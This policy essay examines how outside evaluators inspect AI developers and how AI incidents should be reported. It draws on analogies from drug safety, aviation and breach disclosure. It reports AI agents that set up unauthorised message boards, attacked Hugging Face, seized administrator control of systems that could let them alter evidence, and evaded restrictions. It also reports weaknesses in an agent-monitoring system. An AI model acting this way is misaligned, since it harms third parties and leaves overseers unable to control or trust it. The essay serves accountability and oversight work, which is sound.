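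Under such a clause, the developer's search determines what the evaluator can find. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Such a search mostly finds what the developer already suspects. After METR pointed out this gap, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the unauthorised message board.

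METR tested how complete this larger set was by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An evaluator that cannot run its own searches should at least get a separate source, such as the message board here, to compare with the files it receives.

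METR also could not run the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, but equal access does not help when those employees have none. A clause for incident investigations should therefore also require the developer to store the model securely and keep it available for tests of why it behaved as it did.

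A law can set stronger terms than an evaluator could negotiate. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, describes a draft EU rule on the European Commission's access to general-purpose models. The draft rule covers a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its hosting infrastructure and every level of access the developer's employees have.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models. ITPro reports that the evaluators get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models.

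However, the evaluators have much less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may examine only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

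The blogger thezvi reports that three former OpenAI safety researchers consider these terms a retreat from Altman's promise and think they make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that during his last week at OpenAI he saw evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why anyone was negotiating when Altman had already made a public commitment. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

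OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that the evaluators helped shape the protocols, and that it expects the relationships to deepen after this first phase of agreements. It has a fair argument for limiting access to Slack, where staff discuss personal matters and unrelated business. But staff are also likely to mention odd alerts there. Evaluators might learn from old messages, for example, how far news of the agents' message board had spread inside OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. As a compromise, evaluators could search messages for terms connected with a possible incident, with an outside lawyer removing personal matters first.

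Apollo Research accepted less access than it thinks evaluators need. In a September blog post, it argues that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, because tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. It calls the pilot an ambitious first step. An evaluator in its position must choose between limited access and none, unless other evaluators refuse the same terms or a law sets a minimum.

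### Time on site

METR and Redwood originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice, and METR writes that both return visits substantially deepened its understanding of the incident. Until the third visit, for example, METR thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, referred to a stage of a project, when it was part of an agent's name. If the agreement had ended after two days, METR would have based its published conclusions on a smaller and more selective set of transcripts.

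The shortage of time also led METR to rely on OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse most of the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the unauthorised activity. The analysis produced well over a thousand pages, too many for three people to check thoroughly. One analysing agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another described an agent's proposal to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the proposal was malicious. METR noticed no lies, but it was not confident that it would have detected any.

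METR acknowledges in an article by The Decoder that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. A narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. An agreement can provide for both by having the evaluator publish a short first account and then keep its access to investigate the causes.

OpenAI's November agreements allow more time. Apollo will have a team of six for four months, and Transluce will have six weeks. These periods are reasonable for testing a claim about a model, but an incident could happen after the evaluators leave. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with periodic visits of flexible length only as an interim measure.

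Continuous access would also let evaluators check a developer's fixes. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but CNA reports that the evaluators had not verified this.

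A developer that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as an option, and the Gujarat back-checks worked that way. Unannounced visits are harder to arrange when evaluators need passes, computers and an escort. Evaluators already in the building can get most of the same benefit by choosing without warning which team's logs to read next.

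### Records and unexpected findings

In the test of OpenAI's monitoring system, the evaluators worked on computers that OpenAI issued and kept on its premises. This makes leaks less likely, but it means the developer keeps the evidence. If the two sides later disagree about what a log contained, the evaluator has only its report and memory to rely on. If the developer routinely deletes old logs, checking them a year later may be impossible.

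An outside custodian, such as a law firm, could keep an encrypted copy that neither side can open alone. A cheaper method is for the evaluator to leave with a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a different code, so the evaluator can later prove that a file has changed without having taken any secrets out of the building. But a hash cannot reveal tampering that happened before it was calculated or restore a deleted file.

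The agreed scope of an evaluation matters most when the evaluator finds something unexpected. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the Hugging Face attack, one of them at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation, and whether similar incidents had happened before. Yet several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

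The limits on scope made even the permitted questions harder to answer. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July. Over the next six days, agents gained administrator-level control of the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until 20 July. The agents could therefore have altered this evidence. METR had no transcripts from those days and could not check whether they had, but it thought a material change unlikely.

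A narrow scope can let an investigation start sooner. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company discovered its role in the attack, and published its report four weeks later. Negotiating over every possible question might have delayed the start by months. OpenAI also widened the evaluators' access when they asked, but it could have refused, and it might refuse an evaluator investigating a more embarrassing lead.

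The November agreement lets METR set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind. A better clause would let the evaluator investigate any sign of a possible incident, even outside the agreed subject. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer must grant requests for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and must share that reason. The clause could also set a deadline of a few working days and let the evaluator say publicly that a request was refused. Otherwise the developer could leave the request unanswered until the contract ended.

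### Conversations with employees

OpenAI chooses which employees may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest others. If someone who is not on the approved list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An engineer who wants to report that her manager dismissed an alert is unlikely to ask the company for permission first.

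Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable in some respects, because employees can be mistaken and a casual remark may not reflect what the company knows. But suppose an engineer says that nobody investigated an alert, no document records the decision, and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account. Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, but not what the statement was. A stronger clause would let the evaluator publish the statement without naming the speaker, and note that the developer disputes it or has not confirmed it.

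The risk to employees became a public issue when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual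 property, which he denies.

OpenAI said the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was no more specific. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

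Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company may properly dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and employment law or privacy may prevent it from giving details. Either way, an employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR has a reason to tell METR less. The three researchers warned of this effect in their letter.

The one merit of an approved list is that the people on it know they are allowed to talk. It leaves everyone else more exposed. A drafter could keep the list for routine requests and add a general permission for any employee to tell the evaluator about a suspected incident. The agreement should name the kinds of information that staff may share without asking, and require the developer to tell the evaluator in writing when it removes a contact and why. Such a document would at least have given Korbak and OpenAI an agreed standard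 for judging what he told METR.

### The report and its redactions

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside testers' findings in its own system cards (the documents that accompany new models) "where possible and relevant". When only the developer publishes, it decides what is relevant. It can summarise ten pages of concerns in a sentence, and readers will not know what the evaluator would have emphasised.

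Evaluators that publish their own reports keep more control, but a developer with the right to redact those reports can take much of it away. The table compares the terms of four OpenAI arrangements.

| Work at OpenAI | What OpenAI may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms | Whether it thinks important information is missing |
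| METR and Redwood, test of monitoring | Sensitive information; the public gets only a broad summary | Nothing about redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo, November agreement | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce, November agreement | All results about models used only inside OpenAI | Not announced |

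The monitoring test had the weakest terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions. Readers of such a summary cannot tell whether the evaluators found few weaknesses or the developer removed some from the list. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Secrecy was easier to justify here than in most assessments, because a full account of how to escape OpenAI's monitoring could help someone do so.

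METR's report on the attack shows how marking can work. METR's private report included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased some of the others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets so that readers could recognise them. The first page states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

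Apollo's terms are better still, since they forbid cuts made merely because a finding is unfavourable. But they allow OpenAI to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and a developer can nearly always find something confidential in an internal log. Apollo might then publish a serious conclusion that OpenAI could dispute and readers could not check. A neutral expert, bound to secrecy, could read the passage OpenAI wants to remove and decide whether it is really confidential.

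Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was one of these. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another, it apparently could not tell the public.

The contract should also fix the publication date. Otherwise, a developer that reviews reports before publication could block them by delaying its comments. A report on a July incident that appears the following March is of little use to someone deciding in August whether to trust the developer. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least quarterly, with the developer seeing each one first. They also suggest that the developer make a senior employee accountable for responding, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body.

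### Legal action and the end of the contract

Experts at a workshop organised by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protections for outside evaluators, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. If an access agreement does not mention legal action, ordinary confidentiality and computer misuse law still applies. An evaluator who opens the wrong folder while tracing a suspicious agent could then face a claim for breach of contract. Even if the developer never sues, a small non-profit that could not afford to defend itself might stop searching unfamiliar parts of the developer's systems.

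A stronger protection is a promise by the developer not to sue evaluators over work done in good faith, including honest mistakes about the limits of their access. The developer can still take action over theft or deliberate leaks. It cannot waive another company's rights, so that company could still sue if an evaluator's test damaged its server.

A developer that can end the contract at any time can stop an inquiry that might embarrass it. Allowing termination only for listed breaches, such as leaking secrets, and giving the evaluator time to finish its report would prevent this. The evaluator should also be able to announce that the contract has ended and give its own account of why.

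These protections are of little use when a short contract can lapse. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week assessment with another in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and involve broader access. OpenAI has also "preliminarily agreed" to another METR assessment of its monitoring, but the two have not yet settled the scope. Both evaluators therefore have follow-up work at stake while they write their first reports.

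During the Hugging Face investigation, METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. METR writes that this influenced its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. A ban on fees would not have removed this influence, because METR took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free computing credits for the analysis. The developer and evaluator could reduce this influence by signing the agreement for follow-on work, including its scope and dates, before the evaluator has any findings to report.

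### AEF-1 and the evaluator's other ties

The AI Evaluator Forum published its standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard requires, among other things, that the developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Evaluators also fill in a checklist, which covers, for example, whether any of the staff involved also work for the developer or a direct competitor. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, follows principles that expand on AEF-1.

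The standard runs to about 19 pages, yet Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in it. People involved with the Forum had pointed him to AEF-1 after his first article on its members' ties to the industry. His criticisms, published on 3 December 2026, include these:

- The question about employment covers only people who work for the developer at the time. Someone who left last month, recently finished a consulting job or holds a job offer can truthfully answer no.
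- No specific question would catch an evaluator whose sister holds shares in the developer or whose father invested in it.
- The rule against control applies to the developer under assessment and not to its competitors.
- The standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of future access.
- The evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman gives two examples of the first gap. One person who worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still accurately answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. METR reported the talks on its own disclosures page, which is Bak-Coleman's source, so it told readers more than the question required. He also found that a former OpenAI employee had joined METR and contributed to a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier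 job.

The best defence of AEF-1 is that its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts can cover a job offer or a sister's shares without naming them. But the duty depends on each evaluator's sense of what is relevant, and METR's two reports show that the same organisation can apply it differently. Specific questions would make disclosures easier to compare. Bak-Coleman cites the scientific journal *PNAS*, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and American heart associations, whose guideline panels let a member with a tie join the discussion but not vote. An evaluator could adopt both rules. Apollo Research goes beyond disclosure and excludes people with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer.

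Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI, shows why an assessor's ties to the developer's competitors matter. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman does not know whether Anthropic still owns the stake or has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not rule out the work. OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned it down. An offer of that size could influence a company's owners far more than a fee, even if the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. AEF-1's test of the developer's control would not reveal Anthropic's investment or OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles a contractor that helps to fix faults more than an inspector that reports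 them.

Bak-Coleman's examples show that a completed checklist is weak evidence of independence unless the reader also knows which questions it omitted. None of the examples shows that a tie changed a finding.

### Rotation of staff

An embedded evaluator who stays for years gets better at noticing odd log entries, but what accountants call the familiarity threat also grows. US law limits this threat in audits of listed companies by requiring the lead partner to step down after five years.

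Rotating staff matters less for a six-week visit than for METR's open-ended presence at Anthropic. Replacing everyone at once could also do harm, since a new team might need months to learn what normal activity looks like. An evaluator with a team of six could replace two people a year, so that nobody stays longer than three years and four experienced people always remain. Each newcomer could re-examine a sample of the alerts the team dismissed before she arrived, since she would not yet have friendships to protect or earlier decisions to defend.

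When inspectors rotate, the evaluator should choose the replacements. If the developer can reject them, it can use rotation to get rid of a difficult inspector. Replacing the whole organisation on a schedule carries a similar risk if the developer picks the successor.

### Waiting periods before joining the developer

Charnock and colleagues list waiting periods mainly as a way to protect intellectual property. Developers want to stop evaluators from taking their secrets to competitors, but a clause that bars evaluators only from joining rivals makes them less independent. During the ban, the developer they are assessing is the only leading AI company that can hire them, so they have more reason to please it.

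The clause should therefore also cover the assessed developer and bar job negotiations during the assessment. Under American law, an accounting firm may not audit a listed company if one of the company's most senior executives worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. A similar rule for AI would put part of the burden on the developer, which would lose its evaluator if it hired the evaluator's lead investigator too soon.

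An invented example shows how much a waiting period before joining the developer can reduce an analyst's incentive to write a mild report. She earns $200,000 a year at an evaluator, and the developer would pay her $800,000. She thinks a mild report would raise her chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, and she would expect to stay for three years. Her expected gain from a mild report is 0.10 × 3 × $600,000 = $180,000. If she must wait a year, and there is a 50% chance that the developer will still want her by then, the gain falls to $90,000. If she must wait two years and that chance is 25%, the gain falls to $45,000.

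A waiting period thus reduces the temptation without removing it, and some good researchers will not work for an evaluator if that closes off the best-paid jobs in their field. One year for most staff and two for those who sign the report might be a sensible compromise. The evaluator could offset the loss with higher pay, which its funders would have to accept as part of the price of independence.

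## Reporting to the people harmed and to the authorities

A contract may allow an evaluator to report an incident without requiring it to. If a testing firm discovers that a developer's model has broken into a third party's server, only the law can force the firm to tell the server's owner or the authorities. The AI laws passed so far place nearly all duties to report incidents on developers.

### Who must report under AI law

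California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

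Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
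- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Most of the break-ins of 2026 would probably fall outside this definition, because they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face is the most likely to qualify, as deception, but OpenAI could argue that its agents were evading restrictions without deceiving anyone. Freedman and Hadfield wrote in August 2026 that no independent institution could have required the companies to disclose the July incidents. California already had a reporting law, but its threshold is so high that they were largely right.

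New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a frontier developer has 72 hours to report an incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, which makes it harder to postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. Reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

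In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days. These run from the day the provider learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

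The EU also regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of these systems to report serious incidents. Article 26 separately requires a business that uses a high-risk system to report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes the reporting duties as applying only to providers, which is true of Article 73, the article the guidance explains, but not of Article 26.

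| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Frontier developer | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief |
| Both states, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developer | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovery |
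| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Providers that sign it | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | At most 15 days, less for the gravest cases |
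| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Business using a high-risk system | Provider, then importer or distributor and authority | Immediately |

None of these duties includes telling the affected party. Reports to the EU must identify the victims, but the reports go to officials. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. Data protection laws often require a company to tell its customers when an intruder has taken their personal data, but the company can't do this if it doesn't know about the break-in.

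### What follows for a testing firm

Reporting duties fall only on developers and on businesses that use high-risk systems. A testing firm or embedded evaluator that notices an incident first has no duty to report it under SB 53, the RAISE Act or Article 55. It can report as a member of the public, using a form that California and New York must each provide. But the state office must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. The EU code asks providers to tell outsiders how to report, but does not require outsiders to report.

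New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would make large developers hire a verifier every year, but the verifier would not have to tell the state separately about incidents it found, such as an unreported break-in. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of completing its report, and officials could ask the developer for the full version.

One consequence is that a slow detector can delay the whole process. Suppose a testing firm notices a serious cyberattack by a model on 1 March and tells the developer on 31 March. If the developer's own knowledge starts the clock, these are the deadlines for an incident that each set of rules covers:

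| Rule | Developer's knowledge starts the clock | Testing firm's knowledge starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 3 April | 4 March |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 April | 6 March |
| California | 15 April | 16 March |

A court might decide that a contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's, as it sometimes does in other areas of law, but the AI laws do not settle this. The question matters even when nobody is hiding anything. UK AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about the incident in its tests, longer than the EU code allows for reporting a cybersecurity breach.

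The lack of a legal duty to report also makes reporting riskier for a detector that wants to do it. A firm that volunteers facts about an incident may face a claim for breach of confidence and will find it harder to win the next contract, whereas a firm that the law compels to disclose them can tell its client that it had no choice.

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to silence them, or punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Earlier versions of the bill also covered contractors, but the final definition mentions only employees. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

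Putting the same duty on every detector could cause problems. Officials could receive five reports of one event with different details, and an academic with a small grant might stop testing models if a missed deadline could bring a fine. Developers might also give outsiders less access. A narrower duty could apply only to organisations with access to a developer's non-public systems, and let them file a joint report with the developer. They would have to file alone if the developer refused or missed the deadline.

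### Drug safety and the partner's clock

In drug regulation, a contractor's knowledge can count as its client's. A company that sells a medicine in the EU must report a serious suspected side effect within 15 days and a non-serious one within 90. Under Module VI of the European Medicines Agency's guidelines on drug safety monitoring, these periods start when any of the company's personnel, including sales representatives and contractors, receive the minimum information. The minimum is an identifiable patient, an identifiable source for the report, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction.

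If a hired call centre hears from a patient on Monday and tells the company on Friday, the company has lost four of its 15 days, so companies have a strong reason to demand quick reports from their contractors. Under the guidelines, two companies that market the same drug should also have a detailed agreement on how they exchange safety information, how quickly, and which of them reports to the regulator. The company that holds the licence remains responsible regardless of the agreement.

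Under a similar rule for AI, a commercial tie would encourage a testing firm to report incidents quickly, because a late report could get its client fined. The rule should apply to anyone the developer has given special access, since a rule limited to paid contractors would miss unpaid evaluators such as METR.

The regulator still gets its information through the company with the most to lose, which is a weakness. General Electric told TEPCO about many of the cracks in its reactors, and TEPCO concealed them from the government. If the developer and the testing firm both prefer to stay silent, an earlier deadline will not make them report.

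### Hospitals that report to the regulator themselves

American law gives hospitals their own duty to report harm from medical devices, although they are the manufacturers' customers. Under the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, a hospital that learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death must tell both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who made the device. Nursing homes and outpatient surgical centres have the same duties, but doctors' offices do not.

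The law also removes one reason to keep quiet, because neither side in a private lawsuit can use a hospital's report as evidence unless whoever made the report knew it was false.

Congress passed the law after its investigative arm, the General Accounting Office, reported in 1986 that hospitals told the FDA about less than 1% of their device problems. Most hospitals had no legal duty to report at the time. The law created one, but it did not solve the problem. In 2016 the FDA described inspections of 17 hospitals, prompted by infections from contaminated medical scopes and by a surgical tool that could spread undetected cancer. Some had not reported deaths or serious injuries as required, and staff often did not know the rules or had no training in them. The agency thought these hospitals were probably not unusual.

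Commercial ties are unlikely to be the main reason hospitals fail to report device incidents, because a hospital usually has many suppliers and loses little by annoying one. A nurse may not know whether the pump or the illness killed the patient, and the hospital may fear a lawsuit over its own mistakes. Customers of AI developers would have similar difficulties. A bank whose AI agent sends money to the wrong account may blame its own instructions, and even if it suspects the model, it may not know that a reporting duty exists.

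### NASA's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over running it in 1976. The FAA still provides most of the money.

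A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant describes what happened and writes their name and contact details on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then date-stamp the strip, send it back, and remove identifying details from the report before it goes into a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.

Reporters get two protections. The FAA may not use their reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes, which the scheme does not cover. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but will not impose a fine or suspension if the person:

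- broke the rule inadvertently;
- did not commit a crime, cause an accident or show a lack of competence;
- has had no violation found against them in the previous five years; and
- can prove, with the stamped strip, that they sent the report within ten days.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected about two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, that number doesn't measure how often a mistake occurs. NASA writes that the system has never revealed a reporter's identity. Japan's nuclear regulator, by contrast, gave TEPCO the name of the whistleblower who had reported the company.

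A similar body for AI would be most useful for near misses, such as an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails. Under the EU code, providers should include relevant patterns of near misses in their incident reports, but an evaluator could describe a single near miss to a neutral body without accusing anyone.

The aviation scheme's protections would not be enough, however. Pilots fear a penalty from the FAA, which can promise not to impose one, but an evaluator with commercial ties to the developer mostly fears that the developer will choose another firm next year, which it can do without giving a reason. With only a few leading developers, removing names may not hide who reported. A report without names is also inadequate if an agent has broken into a particular company, because someone has to tell that company.

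### Uber's payment for silence

In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had taken personal data on 57 million of its riders and drivers, including about 600,000 American driving licence numbers. They demanded money, and Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who find a security flaw and report it without exploiting it.

The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data. Uber did not tell the people whose data the hackers had taken, or the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified in that investigation ten days before the hackers contacted the company.

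The public found out a year later, after a new chief executive ordered an investigation. Uber fired Sullivan and in 2018 agreed to pay $148 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The hackers pleaded guilty in 2019. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

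Sullivan's side argued that his team had protected users by identifying the hackers and getting them to delete the data. That may have reduced the harm, but riders and drivers had no chance to judge the risk or protect themselves. Prosecutors said the hackers later attacked other companies, which an early report to the police might have prevented.

The hackers were criminals, so they are a poor comparison for an honest testing firm, but a developer could use the same method of concealment. It could pay someone who has found evidence of a break-in, call the payment a research reward and add a confidentiality clause. The agreement would look much like an ordinary bounty. To prevent this, a bounty contract could state that its confidentiality terms never cover the fact that an incident harmed someone, and never stop the finder from telling that person and the authorities.

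### Why the developer might hear first

The best reason to tell the developer first is that it may be the only party able to stop the incident. It can shut down an agent that is still inside someone's server, while a testing firm may not know where the agent is running. Early publicity could also show criminals how to repeat an attack before anyone has fixed the weakness.

Developers can also rule out false alarms. Suppose a detector has 100 suspected incidents, of which ten are real. If it warned every possible victim immediately, it would send 90 false warnings, and recipients might start to ignore them. Now suppose the developer can check its logs and clear 80 of the false alarms within two days. The detector would then send 20 warnings, half of them justified. If waiting another month eliminated only five more false alarms, it would leave ten real victims exposed for a month to spare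 five others an unnecessary check. (These numbers are invented.)

These arguments support giving the developer a head start of hours or days. A longer delay makes it more likely that a victim's logs will disappear before the victim knows to save them. It also lets the developer settle on a description of the event before anyone can challenge it. And a detector that hopes for more work from the developer will find it easy to keep granting requests for extra time.

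Telling an affected party requires much less information than telling the public. A warning that an AI agent used a particular account on 12 May lets the owner secure it without revealing how the agent escaped from its test environment. The risk of copycats is therefore a weak reason not to tell victims.

### A fixed deadline

People who find software flaws have argued about the same choice for decades. Some told only the manufacturer, which might do nothing for years, while others published immediately and left users exposed. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the manufacturer privately and sets a date for publication.

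CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the manufacturer fixes the flaw in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. But it allows only seven days when attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Most AI incidents resemble this last situation because someone has already been affected.

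In 2025 Project Zero also began a trial of announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, whose product is affected and when the deadline expires, but not the technical details. A testing firm with a similar policy could have revealed in early August 2026 that it had notified Google and other developers, about six weeks before the public found out.

Providers that sign the EU code must give enough independent outside evaluators free access to their models. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith, handle data responsibly and follow the provider's disclosure policy. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, that policy must let evaluators publish within 30 business days, unless a heightened systemic risk justifies a longer delay. The code does not require evaluators to publish.

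A timetable for reporting incidents could set a short deadline for telling victims and a longer one for telling the public. The periods suggested below start when the detector has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident occurred.

| Recipient | Deadline | What the detector provides |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The same day | Everything needed to stop the incident and check the facts |
| Affected party | Three days, or immediately if the intrusion continues | What the system accessed, when, and what to change or preserve |
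| Authority | Five days | The known facts, the open questions and a list of who has been told |
| Public | 30 business days | What happened, whose system was involved and how serious it was, without the victim's name if it prefers |

The developer should not be able to extend these deadlines alone. A regulator or coordination centre could grant and announce an extension if publication would expose an unfixed weakness. The detector needs to accept the timetable before it starts work, because a firm that proposes a deadline after finding something embarrassing will appear to be threatening its client.

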